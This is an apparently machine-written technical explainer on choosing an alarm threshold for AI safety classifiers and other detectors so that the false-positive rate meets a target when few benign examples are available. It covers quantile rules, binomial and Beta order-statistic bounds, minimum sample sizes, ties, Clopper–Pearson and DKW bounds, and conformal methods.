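# Setting a safety classifier's threshold for a target false-positive rate when few negative examples are available

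## What it means to set a threshold for a false-positive target

A safety classifier is a program that examines the input or output of an AI system and gives it a numerical score. The higher the score, the more the text resembles something the system should refuse or a person should review. Some classifiers are separate language models trained to recognise requests for help with weapons or malware. Others, called probes, are small formulas applied to the internal activations of the model that is answering the user. To act on the scores, the operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. Depending on the system, the alarm blocks the request, passes it to a classifier that uses more compute, or sends it to a human reviewer.

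A negative, or benign input, is one that should not raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that raise one anyway, and the true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of harmful inputs that raise one. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so an operator who raises it to get fewer false alarms will usually miss more harmful inputs.

The true FPR is the probability that a new negative from a stated population scores above the threshold. It cannot be observed directly, unlike the realised FPR, which is the share of negatives flagged in a particular test set. The target, written α, is the highest true FPR an operator will accept. Operators choose the threshold with a calibration set, a set of labelled examples used only for this purpose and not for training. Because the calibration set is a random draw, the chosen threshold's true FPR can exceed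 α by chance. A careful operator therefore also states a confidence, 1 − δ, which is the probability, over draws of the calibration set, that the chosen threshold meets the target.

### Why targets are low

Classifiers need low false-positive rates (FPRs) largely because services handle so many requests. If a service receives one million harmless requests a day, an FPR of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and 0.1% still produces 1,000. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) puts the rates that deployed classifiers need at "often below 1%". Some operators go much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated several of these to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat,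 a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, including any harmful ones.

An operator can also set the target FPR by dividing the number of false alarms that staff can handle per day by the daily number of negatives. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting intruders who map a company's network through its directory service, uses this approach and allows an average of fewer than one false positive per customer per day. On one validation set, that limit corresponded to an FPR of 8%. The same rate would be unworkable for a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, because it would flag up to 80,000 harmless ones.

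The rarity of harmful inputs pushes targets down further. What a reviewer experiences is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and precision depends on how common harmful inputs are as well as on the classifier. If π is the harmful share of all inputs, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which 8 of every 100 queries are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones produces about 7 correct flags and 9 false ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. If the FPR were 1% and everything else stayed the same, 89% would be correct.

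Eight in a hundred is a high rate of abuse. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which makes two records in 100,000 harmful. With perfect detection and an FPR of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. If the FPR rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson also drew on research into plant control rooms to argue that operators stop believing an alarm long before 98% of its warnings are false, perhaps when half are.

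By the same formula, the odds that an alarm is right equal the odds that an input is harmful multiplied by TPR/FPR. The operator controls only TPR/FPR and often does not know the odds that an input is harmful. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting invented references in papers, treats the share of invented references as an estimate because published findings constrain it only loosely. If 2% are invented, the language model GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. If the 2% is wrong, the precision changes but the model's TPR and FPR stay the same. This is a good practical reason to set targets on the FPR, which an operator can check with harmless examples alone.

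### Only negatives fix the false-positive rate

The FPR is a proportion of negatives, so adding ten thousand attacks to the calibration set does not help the operator estimate it. For example, *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) sets the threshold using only the scores of healthy cases, at the point that 5% of them exceed. It then uses the faulty cases to measure the share that the threshold misses, which is 1.69% in its illustration.

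Other ways of choosing a threshold do not control the FPR. One is to cut a classifier's probability output at 0.5, as Chegini and colleagues did with a Llama-3-8B model that they had trained for safety classification and that reasoned in text before giving its verdict. Its FPR averaged 15.3% over nine safety benchmarks and ranged from 6.7% to 44.1%. Another is to maximise TPR − FPR, the Youden statistic, which gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. *CrisisFake* (2026), on detecting machine-written posts about disasters, reports a threshold of this kind but calculates its thresholds for controlled FPRs separately.

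Researchers most often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and an AUROC fixes no threshold at all. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful input and S⁻ that of the harmless one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Doubling every score would leave the AUROC unchanged and double the threshold the operator needs.

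A high AUROC does not guarantee that a good threshold exists at the target FPR. Suppose every harmful input scores higher than 94% of negatives and lower than the top 5%. The AUROC is then between 0.94 and 0.95, which most researchers would consider good, but at a 5% FPR the classifier catches nothing. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) reports a similar result for a detector that compares a model's internal representations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Against one family of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) on Llama-2, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a threshold aimed at a 5% FPR. When the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose to 100%.

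AUROC and TPR at a target false-positive rate can also move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a probe to optimize only its performance at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its TPR at a 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. This is only an illustration, because Gao had already inspected the test results and calls the finding exploratory, and a separate attempt at a 5% target made detection worse.

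### How negatives come to be scarce

Usable negative examples are scarce even though harmless text is abundant, because they must be labelled, held out of training, and similar to the text the classifier will be used on.

Negative examples are scarce partly because researchers build safety benchmarks to collect attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pools four families of benchmarks for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. The pool holds 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign examples, but some of its subsets contain a single class, and an FPR can't be calculated for those that contain only attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset of attacks from a public contest to hijack an email assistant, acknowledges that the benign sets used to set its defences' 5% thresholds were relatively short, and adds a check on 1,000 ordinary emails.

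Labels also cost money, especially for the negatives that matter most, which are those that score near the threshold. A recipe is easy to label, but it will never score near the threshold. A question about how phishing works may well score near it, and somebody has to decide whether the question is harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses 1,472 benign prompts that are close in subject to what its detectors look for, including 600 written for the purpose under guidelines. Automatic labelling is cheaper, and Tehabsim and colleagues used it for WildChat, but they list it as a limitation because a mislabelled attack would count as a false alarm.

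A new product has no traffic before launch, so its operator has to take negatives from public datasets, an older product, or what a small group of testers typed.

Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. Negative examples can be scarce for them because the unit on which one alarm is counted may be a whole run or task instead of a single prompt. Gao tested a monitor on agents working in a customer-management program. The test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but only 28 independent task templates with a harmless outcome. The calibration side had 23, too few to support even a 10% target at 95% confidence, so the procedure abstained, setting no finite threshold and raising no alarms.

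### The usual practice, and an example

Most researchers set the threshold at the empirical (1 − α) quantile of the negative scores, which is the 99th percentile for a 1% target. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) defines the threshold exactly as the smallest value t such that at least a fraction 1 − α of the calibration scores are at or below t. An input raises an alarm only if its score exceeds t.

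Suppose an operator has 100 benign prompts, 20 from each of five sources, and a target false-positive rate of 1%. A source is where an example comes from, such as a dataset, product, user group or stream of traffic. The operator sorts the 100 scores and sets the threshold at the second-highest, which is the smallest value with at least 99 scores at or below it. Only the highest-scoring prompt is above the threshold, so the false-positive rate on these prompts is 1%.

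The arithmetic works, but the threshold depends almost entirely on a couple of prompts. If the three highest scores are 0.97, 0.91 and 0.74, the threshold is 0.91. Had the operator happened to collect an unremarkable prompt instead of the top one, the threshold would be 0.74, and the classifier would catch all the harmful requests scoring between 0.74 and 0.91 that it misses at the higher threshold. The problem is worse within a single source. Each of the source's 20 prompts is 5% of its sample, so the quantile rule returns the highest score and flags none of those prompts.

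With few negative examples, the conventions for ties and interpolation also matter. If the two highest scores are both 0.91 and the threshold is 0.91, the strict rule flags neither prompt, while a rule that also flags scores equal to the threshold flags both, twice the target. Some statistical software interpolates, placing the threshold between two observed scores. *CrisisFake* instead considers only the thresholds at which some decision on the calibration data changes, and reports the threshold as undefined if none satisfies the constraint.

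A 1% rate obtained this way holds on the calibration sample by construction, even for a classifier that assigns scores at random. *DANTE* (2026), which searches a gravitational-wave observatory's data for anomalies, describes an earlier 99th-percentile threshold as fixing "a one-percent exceedance fraction on the calibration sample". It adds that this does not by itself establish a rate for new data, even though the sample had 150,000 segments. *IdeaLens* (2026), on detecting AI-generated ideas in long documents, uses the quantile rule but fits a threshold only where at least 25 calibration negatives are expected to exceed it. The operator with 100 prompts and a 1% target expects only one. *IdeaLens* has 80,000 human-written documents, which allows targets down to about 0.03%.

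### Support, detection and transfer

"Does the threshold work?" hides three questions with different answers, and Gao's analysis separates them.

One question is whether the sample can support the target at all. The answer depends on the number of negatives and the confidence the operator wants, not on the quality of the classifier. Gao calls this tail identifiability, because a low FPR depends on the few highest negative scores, which form the tail of their distribution. For the operator with 100 prompts, the question is whether one alarm in 100 is good evidence that the true FPR is no more than 1%.

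Another question is whether the classifier still catches harmful inputs at the resulting threshold (tail separability). This cannot be measured from the 100 benign prompts, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the rate of missed harm. When Chegini and colleagues tightened their reasoning classifier from the 0.5 cut to a 1% FPR, its average recall dropped from 76.9% to 13.8%. The same kind of classifier answering without written reasoning had 40.0% recall at the same FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, at a nominal 1% FPR, no detector based on model internals averaged more than 41.6% detection across twelve families of attack, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

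Another question is whether the threshold transfers, keeping its false-positive rate on data from another source. An FPR is always specific to a population. *PIDS-Bench* warns that rates on its security-themed prompts do not predict the rate on a product's traffic unless one knows how much of that traffic has the same theme. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, accordingly separates false-positive rates by kind of benign input, including short prompts likely to trigger false positives and random long-context traffic, which appears only in the test data. Thresholds can fail on such unfamiliar data, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they moved theirs from curated instructions to real users' prompts.

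More negatives from the same sources help with support, but as Gao points out, they don't guarantee detection or transfer. In the example, a true FPR of exactly 1% across five equally weighted sources could mean 5% in one source and zero in the other four. If the product's users resemble that one source, a million harmless requests a day would produce 50,000 false alarms.

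## What a given number of negatives can prove

The operator with 100 benign prompts can calculate how far the true FPR may differ from the 1% seen in the sample without knowing how the scores are distributed. The calculation assumes that the classifier wasn't trained on these prompts and that they are independent draws from the population it will face. The second assumption fails if, say, the sample contains many near-copies of one prompt.

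### From ranks to probabilities

We assume for now that no two inputs ever get the same score. For each negative, let U be the share of the population of negatives that scores above it, so a prompt with U = 0.004 has 0.4% of negatives above it. By definition, 1% of the population has a U below 0.01, 5% has a U below 0.05, and so on, so U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any classifier. The operator cannot see any prompt's U but knows how the prompts rank, because a higher score means a smaller U.

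If the operator sets the threshold at the r-th highest of n scores and raises an alarm only above it, the true FPR equals the U of that prompt. It is therefore the r-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers. For it to lie near some value u, r − 1 of the numbers must fall below u and n − r must fall above. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density

f(u) = n! / ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) · u^(r−1) · (1 − u)^(n−r),

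which is the Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. Its mean is r/(n + 1).

What the operator needs is the chance that the true FPR exceeds α. This happens exactly when fewer than r of the n prompts come from the top α of the population. Each prompt comes from there with probability α, so the number that do is binomial, and

P(true FPR > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1).

To keep the FPR within 1%, the threshold must be in the top 1% of the population's scores. The highest score in the sample is in that range only if the sample contains at least one prompt from the top 1%, and the second-highest only if it contains at least two. A sample of 100 contains one such prompt on average, but 37% of samples that size contain none.

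### The ranked-score rule

The operator can now choose r before looking at any scores. The ranked-score rule takes the largest r for which P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) is at most δ, and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score. A larger r lowers the threshold and catches more harmful inputs, so this is the most sensitive threshold that this argument can justify. If the probability exceeds δ even for r = 1, the operator abstains.

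Tong, Feng and Li (2016) call this the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. "Neyman-Pearson" refers to the theory of hypothesis testing that limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. "Umbrella" means that the method works with any classifier that produces a score, from logistic regression to random forests. Tong, Feng and Li count ranks upwards from the lowest score, so their k is n − r + 1.

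Their version also trains the classifier. It splits the negatives randomly into two halves, trains on one half together with all the positives, and ranks the scores of the other half to set the threshold. It can also repeat the split several times and take a majority vote, although the proof covers only a single split. Halving leaves few examples for the threshold when the class is scarce. In one of their examples, which predicts the start of state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations belong to the class whose error they want to limit. That leaves 30 after the split, too few to support a target below 7.4% at 90% confidence. An operator who buys a finished classifier can use every negative to set the threshold.

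An upper tolerance limit is a value, calculated from a sample, that at least a stated share of the population does not exceed, with a stated confidence. A threshold for a 1% FPR target is an upper tolerance limit for 99% of negatives. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies the same rule to photographs of manufactured parts and calls it a one-sided tolerance limit. It cites a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks on the sample sizes such limits require.

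*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses the umbrella algorithm with neural networks that classify molecules, points out that estimates of the 99th percentile can err in either direction. Even a very accurate estimate will be too low about half the time, and using it as the threshold will then push the FPR above the target. The ranked-score rule makes this less likely by deliberately setting the threshold high.

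Tong and colleagues give the correct formula for the rule, but the version that Liu and colleagues print swaps α and 1 − α. With 100 negatives, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the printed version would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and flag 90 of the 100 negatives.

### The fewest negatives that support a target

The highest score is the most cautious threshold the rule can choose. With r = 1, the probability of missing the target is the probability that no prompt comes from the top α, which is (1 − α)^n. For this to be at most δ, the sample must satisfy

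n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

rounded up. At 95% confidence, the operator needs 29 negatives for a 10% target, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Tong and colleagues list two of their example counts the wrong way round: a 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29 and a 5% target at 90% confidence needs 45.

The minimum is close to 3/α, a version of the rule of three. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and −ln(1 − α) is close to α when α is small. The approximation gives 30, 60, 300 and 3,000 for the four targets above, slightly more than the exact counts.

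Lowering the target false-positive rate increases the minimum number of negatives far more than raising the confidence level does. For a 1% target, the minimum is 230 negatives at 90% confidence, 299 at 95%, and 459 at 99%. At 95% confidence, cutting the target from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum by about ten.

Gao's agent monitor, which abstained, had 23 negatives but needed 29 to meet a 10% target with 95% confidence. Setting the alarm threshold at the highest negative score would have met the target with 91% confidence. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset of 181 patients, of whom only 31 have mesothelioma. To keep the share of mesothelioma patients misclassified below 5% with 95% confidence, the rule needs at least 59 of them, none used for training. The researchers instead assume that the data follow a normal distribution,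 which removes the minimum sample size but makes the guarantee depend on that assumption.

An operator below the minimum who makes no such assumption can collect more negatives, accept a higher target, or accept less confidence.

### The operator with 100 prompts

If a classifier flags only requests that score above the highest of 100 harmless prompts, its expected FPR is 1/101, or 0.99%. The true FPR varies widely from one sample of 100 to another, with a long upper tail. Half of such thresholds have a true FPR below 0.69%, and one in twenty has a true FPR above 2.95%. The chance of meeting a 1% target is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that target allows 10,000 false alarms a day, but the operator can be 95% confident only that the expected number is no higher than 29,500.

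The usual quantile rule does worse, because it sets the threshold at the second-highest score in order to flag exactly one prompt. The expected FPR is then 1.98%, the 95% upper bound is 4.66%, and the chance of meeting the 1% target is only 26%. This seemingly minor programming choice, using the second-highest score instead of the highest, more than halves the chance of meeting the target. Software that interpolates between scores is no safer. If the two highest scores are 0.97 and 0.91, a common default places the 99th percentile at 0.9106, just above the second-highest score, and the operator can claim only the guarantee for a threshold of 0.91.

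For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the operator should therefore abstain. The same 100 prompts support looser targets. Setting the threshold at the highest score supports a 3% target, the second-highest supports 5% with 96% confidence, and the fifth-highest supports 10% with 98%. The threshold the operator calculated as a 99th percentile is therefore reasonable for a 5% target. The 20 prompts available within one of the five sources support no target below 13.9%.

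The 95% refers to repeated draws of the 100 prompts. Any one threshold has a single true FPR, and we can't tell from the calibration scores whether the threshold came from an unlucky draw. Basic conformal methods give a weaker guarantee because they limit only the average FPR over such draws, not the share of draws that fail.

### What 150 negatives support

Deng worked out the same trade-off for 150 normal images, the number used to calibrate each inspection system in that study. The table restates the trade-off at 95% confidence, with ranks counted from the highest score.

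| Target FPR | Fewest negatives for any threshold | Threshold with 150 negatives | Confidence with 150 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9th-highest score | 96.93% |
| 5% | 59 | 3rd-highest score | 98.18% |
| 2% | 149 | highest score | 95.17% |
| 1% | 299 | none | at most 77.85% |
| 0.5% | 598 | none | at most 52.85% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | none | at most 13.94% |

With 150 negatives, the lowest false-positive target an operator can support at 95% confidence is 1.98%. To reach it, the operator has to recalculate which ranked score to use as the threshold for each target. An operator who always uses the ninth-highest score cannot claim a rate below 9.4%.

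Deng applied the 10% row to three detectors on three kinds of image, and averaged the realised FPR over three random splits of the data. The nine averages ran from 4.8% to 6.8%. This matches the Beta distribution, under which the ninth-highest of 150 scores has an expected FPR of 9/151, or 6.0%. Because the guarantee requires a threshold with an expected FPR below the 10% target, the detector misses more defects than it would at an FPR of 10%.

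On a second dataset, photographs of magnetic tiles, five of six thresholds had a realised FPR below 10%, and one reached 12.3% on 786 new images. One failure in six is more than the 3% the rule allows, but six thresholds from three splits are too few to show that the rule fails too often. A single failure also doesn't indicate a mistake, because the guarantee allows for some failures.

The rule does not make detection stable. One of Deng's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.974, which varied by only about 0.006 between splits, but the share of small defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The threshold may not explain all of that variation, because there were only 33 small defects and each split also changed the detector's reference images.

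### What larger samples buy

With the minimum number of negatives, an operator can show that a threshold meets the target, but that threshold is usually much stricter than necessary. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, an operator with 299 negatives must use the highest negative score as the threshold, which gives an expected FPR of 0.33%. With 473 negatives the operator can use the second-highest score, and with 1,000 the fifth-highest, for an expected FPR of 0.50%. With 10,000 the operator can use the 84th-highest, for an expected FPR of 0.84%. All these thresholds meet the target with at least 95% confidence, but larger samples let the operator set a lower threshold and catch more of the harmful inputs that score near it.

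Even 10,000 negatives leave considerable uncertainty about the true FPR when the target is very low. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a company has secretly replaced a certified image generator with a cheaper one. A false positive is an image from the certified generator that the system rejects. Yao and Juarez calibrate on 10,000 certified images, setting the threshold at the 50th-highest score for a nominal FPR of 0.5% and at the 10th-highest for 0.1%. Using the Beta distribution, they calculate that the true FPR falls between 0.371% and 0.647% in 95% of calibration samples for the first threshold, and between 0.048% and 0.171% for the second. The one-sided 95% upper bounds are 0.621% and 0.157%.

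A nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% may actually be half that or 1.7 times as much. Each threshold has only a slightly better than even chance of meeting its nominal target. To meet the targets with 95% confidence, Yao and Juarez would have to raise the thresholds to the 39th-highest and 5th-highest scores.

An operator who wants to know in advance how precisely a sample will pin down the FPR can use a simpler formula. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, is concerned with security classifiers that a company retrains often, where an FPR that is too low after an update causes trouble as well as one that is too high. At a fixed threshold with a true FPR of α, the share of n negatives flagged has a standard error of √(α(1 − α)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within two standard errors. Setting two standard errors equal to a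 fraction w of α, and treating 1 − α as 1, gives

n ≈ 4/(w²α).

For a 1% target, an operator needs 1,600 negatives to estimate the FPR to within half its value, 6,400 to within a quarter (w = 25%) and 40,000 to within a tenth. For a 0.1% target, each figure is ten times larger, and Berlin's 64,000 negatives for w = 25% correspond to a range from 0.075% to 0.125%.

Rearranging the formula gives nα ≈ 4/w², where nα is the number of negatives the operator expects to see above the threshold. The margin w therefore depends only on that number. Whatever the target, it takes about 16 false alarms in the sample for a margin of one half, 64 for a quarter and 400 for a tenth.

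The formula uses the normal approximation to the binomial, which is inaccurate when the expected number of false alarms is small. For 100 prompts and a 1% target, it gives w = 2, an interval from −1% to 3%, so the operator should use the exact binomial distribution instead. With large samples, the ranking convention hardly matters. Berlin estimates that with 50,000 negatives and a 0.1% target, correcting the usual convention's bias changes the estimated FPR by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28%.

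### Ties and coarse scores

The derivation assumed that no two inputs share a score. Real classifiers often produce tied scores, for example when a language model grades prompts from 0 to 10 or when software rounds probabilities to two decimals. The exact Beta distribution then no longer applies, but the guarantee still holds as long as the classifier flags only inputs that score strictly above the threshold.

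Deng gives a short proof. Let q be the lowest score with at least a share 1 − α of negatives at or below it. Then at most a share α of negatives score strictly above q, and at least a share α score q or higher. If r or more of the calibration scores are at least q, the r-th highest is also at least q, so at most a share α of negatives score strictly above it. Each calibration score is at least q with probability α or more, so the chance of getting r or more such scores is at least as high as for a binomial with success probability exactly α. Ties can only make the rule safer than the formula implies.

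When many prompts share a score, alarming at the threshold as well as strictly above it can push the FPR past the target. Suppose a language model grades prompts from 0 to 10, and 0.4% of benign prompts get a 10 and another 3.6% get a 9. With 1,000 negatives and a 1% target, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. In about 63% of samples, fewer than five prompts have a 10, so the threshold is 9. Alarming strictly above 9 then gives a true FPR of 0.4%, while alarming at 9 or above gives 4%, four times the target.

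In the other 37% of samples, at least five prompts score 10, so the threshold is 10 and the classifier never flags anything. This satisfies the FPR guarantee but makes the classifier useless. More data cannot fill the gap in this grading scale, which has no threshold with an FPR between 0.4% and 4%.

The best remedy is a finer score, such as a model's probability for its answer instead of the grade it writes out, or a classifier's raw output instead of a probability that has rounded up to 1. Berlin found that on a dataset of card transactions, the probabilities from a boosted-tree model (one that adds up many small decision trees) saturated at an FPR of around 0.1%, while a logistic regression had enough resolution to go lower. Alternatively, the operator can break ties with a small random number. This restores the exact Beta distribution and allows targets between the steps, but two identical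 prompts may then get different decisions, which is awkward to explain to a user whose request was blocked.

The ranked-score rule also needs every input to have a score. In one of Deng's runs, two percentiles that the detector used to rescale its outputs were identical, so the rescaling divided by zero and none of the required calibration or test scores was usable. Deng reported the run as a failure instead of substituting a different score afterwards.

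### Testing a threshold on new negatives

Once an operator has fixed a threshold, however it was chosen, a fresh set of negatives can test it. Each new negative raises an alarm with the same unknown probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), so the number of alarms is binomial. The standard exact method for bounding the FPR is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If x of n negatives raise alarms, the one-sided upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the value p that solves P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ x) = δ. At any higher FPR, the probability of seeing x or fewer alarms would be below δ. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end.

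Berlin tested a threshold for an unusually low target FPR of 0.01%. He fitted the calibration on 59,706 benign transactions, then tested the threshold on 139,315 others and got 13 false alarms. The realised FPR was 0.0093%, close to the target, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Even with a test set this large, the true rate could be well above the target.

This interval describes one particular threshold. The Beta distribution describes the thresholds that a procedure would produce over many calibration samples, before anyone has tested them. The two can disagree without contradiction. When Deng's one bad threshold flagged 12.3% of 786 new images, the 95% interval for that threshold ran from 10.2% to 14.8%, good evidence that it missed the 10% target even though the procedure behind it meets the target at least 95% of the time. (Deng used the Wilson interval,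 a close approximation to Clopper–Pearson.)

An operator needs many new negatives to reliably confirm that a threshold meets its target FPR. Suppose the operator requires a 95% upper confidence bound of at most 1% and has 299 new negatives. The threshold passes only if none of them raises an alarm. A threshold with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the target, would pass just 22% of the time. With small test sets, a failed test is therefore weak evidence that the true FPR exceeds the target.

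If a Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated from the calibration set instead of new negatives, its upper bound is correct for the ranked-score rule, but the rest of the interval is not. When the threshold is the r-th highest score, r − 1 calibration scores lie strictly above it, and putting x = r − 1 into the Clopper–Pearson equation gives the same upper bound as the Beta distribution. With r = 1, the calibration set has no false alarms, so the FPR measured on it and the lower end of the interval are both zero, although the expected FPR with 100 prompts is 0.99%.

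Even the upper bound depends on the operator having fixed r before seeing the scores. The bound still holds if the operator later raises the threshold, but it may not hold if they lower it because of a convenient gap in the scores or choose among several classifiers. For example, if ten classifiers each have a fixed threshold and a true FPR of 1%, each has a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 299 negatives. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one raises none. An operator who keeps that one and calculates its interval as if it were the only classifier tested will report an upper bound of 1%. To allow for ten attempts, the operator can divide δ by ten, which raises the minimum for a 1% target from 299 negatives to 528.

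### A bound for every threshold at once

Some operators don't want to commit to a rank in advance. They would like to plot the FPR at every possible threshold, look at detection as well, and then choose. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality permits this. If F is the true share of negatives at or below each score and F̂ is the share in the sample, then

P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

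Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which holds at every threshold at once. The operator can pick any threshold after seeing the data and add the margin to the share of calibration negatives above that threshold.

The DKW margin is large for small samples. With 100 negatives and 95% confidence, it is 13.6 percentage points. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 100 scores, so that no calibration prompt raises an alarm, DKW guarantees only that the true FPR is at most 13.6%, while the exact bound is 2.95%. A one-sided version of DKW is fairer, since the operator only worries about an FPR that is too high, but it still gives 12.2%.

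DKW does badly at low target FPRs because its margin has the same width at every threshold. The share of a sample that scores above a threshold varies most near the median and much less in the tail. At a true FPR of 1%, the standard error is only a fifth of what it is at the median. The DKW margin has to be wide enough for thresholds near the median, which would flag about half of all harmless requests, so it is wider than an operator with a low target needs.

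As the target α falls, the exact minimum number of negatives grows in proportion to 1/α, while the number required by DKW grows in proportion to 1/α². For a 1% target with no calibration negatives above the threshold, one-sided DKW requires 14,979 negatives, compared with 299 for the ranked-score rule. An operator with only a few candidate thresholds does much better by naming them in advance and dividing δ among them.

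## What weaker guarantees and stronger assumptions add

With 100 negatives, a 1% target and a required confidence of 95%, the ranked-score rule gives no threshold. To get one, the operator can accept a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, or assume something about the score distribution.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal prediction methods use a calibration set to attach a known error rate to a model's output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) introduces them with an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels, large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the calibration examples are not used in training.

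The same rule can set an alarm threshold. It puts the threshold at the r-th highest of the n negative scores, where

r = (n + 1)α, rounded down.

This works because a new negative, if nothing distinguishes it from the n calibration negatives, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined set. The chance that it scores above the r-th highest calibration score is therefore r/(n + 1), which is at most α. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the n + 1 inputs would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy this.

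Since r must be at least 1, the rule needs n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a 1% target, that is 99 negatives, about a third of what the ranked-score rule needs at 95% confidence. The operator with 100 prompts would set the threshold at the highest score, one rank stricter than the usual 99th percentile.

The true FPR still varies around the average by almost the same amount as in the example with 100 prompts. A threshold set from 99 negatives meets the 1% target in only 63% of samples, and its true FPR is above 2.98% in 5% of samples.

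| Target FPR | Fewest negatives for the average guarantee | Chance that this threshold meets the target | 95% upper bound on its true FPR | Fewest negatives for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 61.3% | 28.3% | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 62.3% | 14.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 63.0% | 2.98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 63.2% | 0.30% | 2,995 |

More negatives do not make a conformal threshold more likely to meet the target. With 500 negatives, the number in Angelopoulos and Bates's example, and a 1% target, the conformal rule chooses the fifth-highest score, while the ranked-score rule would choose the second-highest. The conformal threshold's chance of meeting the target falls to 56%, and it tends towards 50% as the sample grows because the rule sets the average false-positive rate as close to α as it can. Misses do get smaller with more negatives, and with 500 the 95% upper bound on the false-positive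 rate is 1.82%.

Whether a guarantee on the average false-positive rate is enough depends on what the operator averages over. Suppose a company sets a separate threshold for each of 200 products, using 99 fresh negatives for each. About 74 products will have a false-positive rate above 1%, but the average across products will be close to 1%, and a shared team of reviewers may only care about that average. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year doesn't get the benefit of this averaging.

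*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the average guarantee to monitors for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A negative is a run in which the robot succeeds. Because the monitor scores every step, the method keeps only the highest score from each successful run and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. The bound then covers the chance of a false alarm at any step of a successful run.

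### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee beyond yes-or-no errors. If k of n calibration negatives raise an alarm at some threshold, the method accepts that threshold when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next input as a false alarm, because its score is still unknown. For ordinary alarms, the lowest acceptable threshold is the same as in split conformal prediction. With 99 negatives and a 1% target, for example, k must be zero.

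The difference appears when an error can be partial. For example, an operator might want to limit the share of each harmless session that a classifier interrupts, which could be zero for one user and a fifth for another. The method then replaces k with the sum of these shares, provided that raising the threshold never increases any of them. *CARE* (2026), a paper on checking machine-written medical summaries, uses this version to control hallucinations and states that exchangeability is enough for the guarantee.

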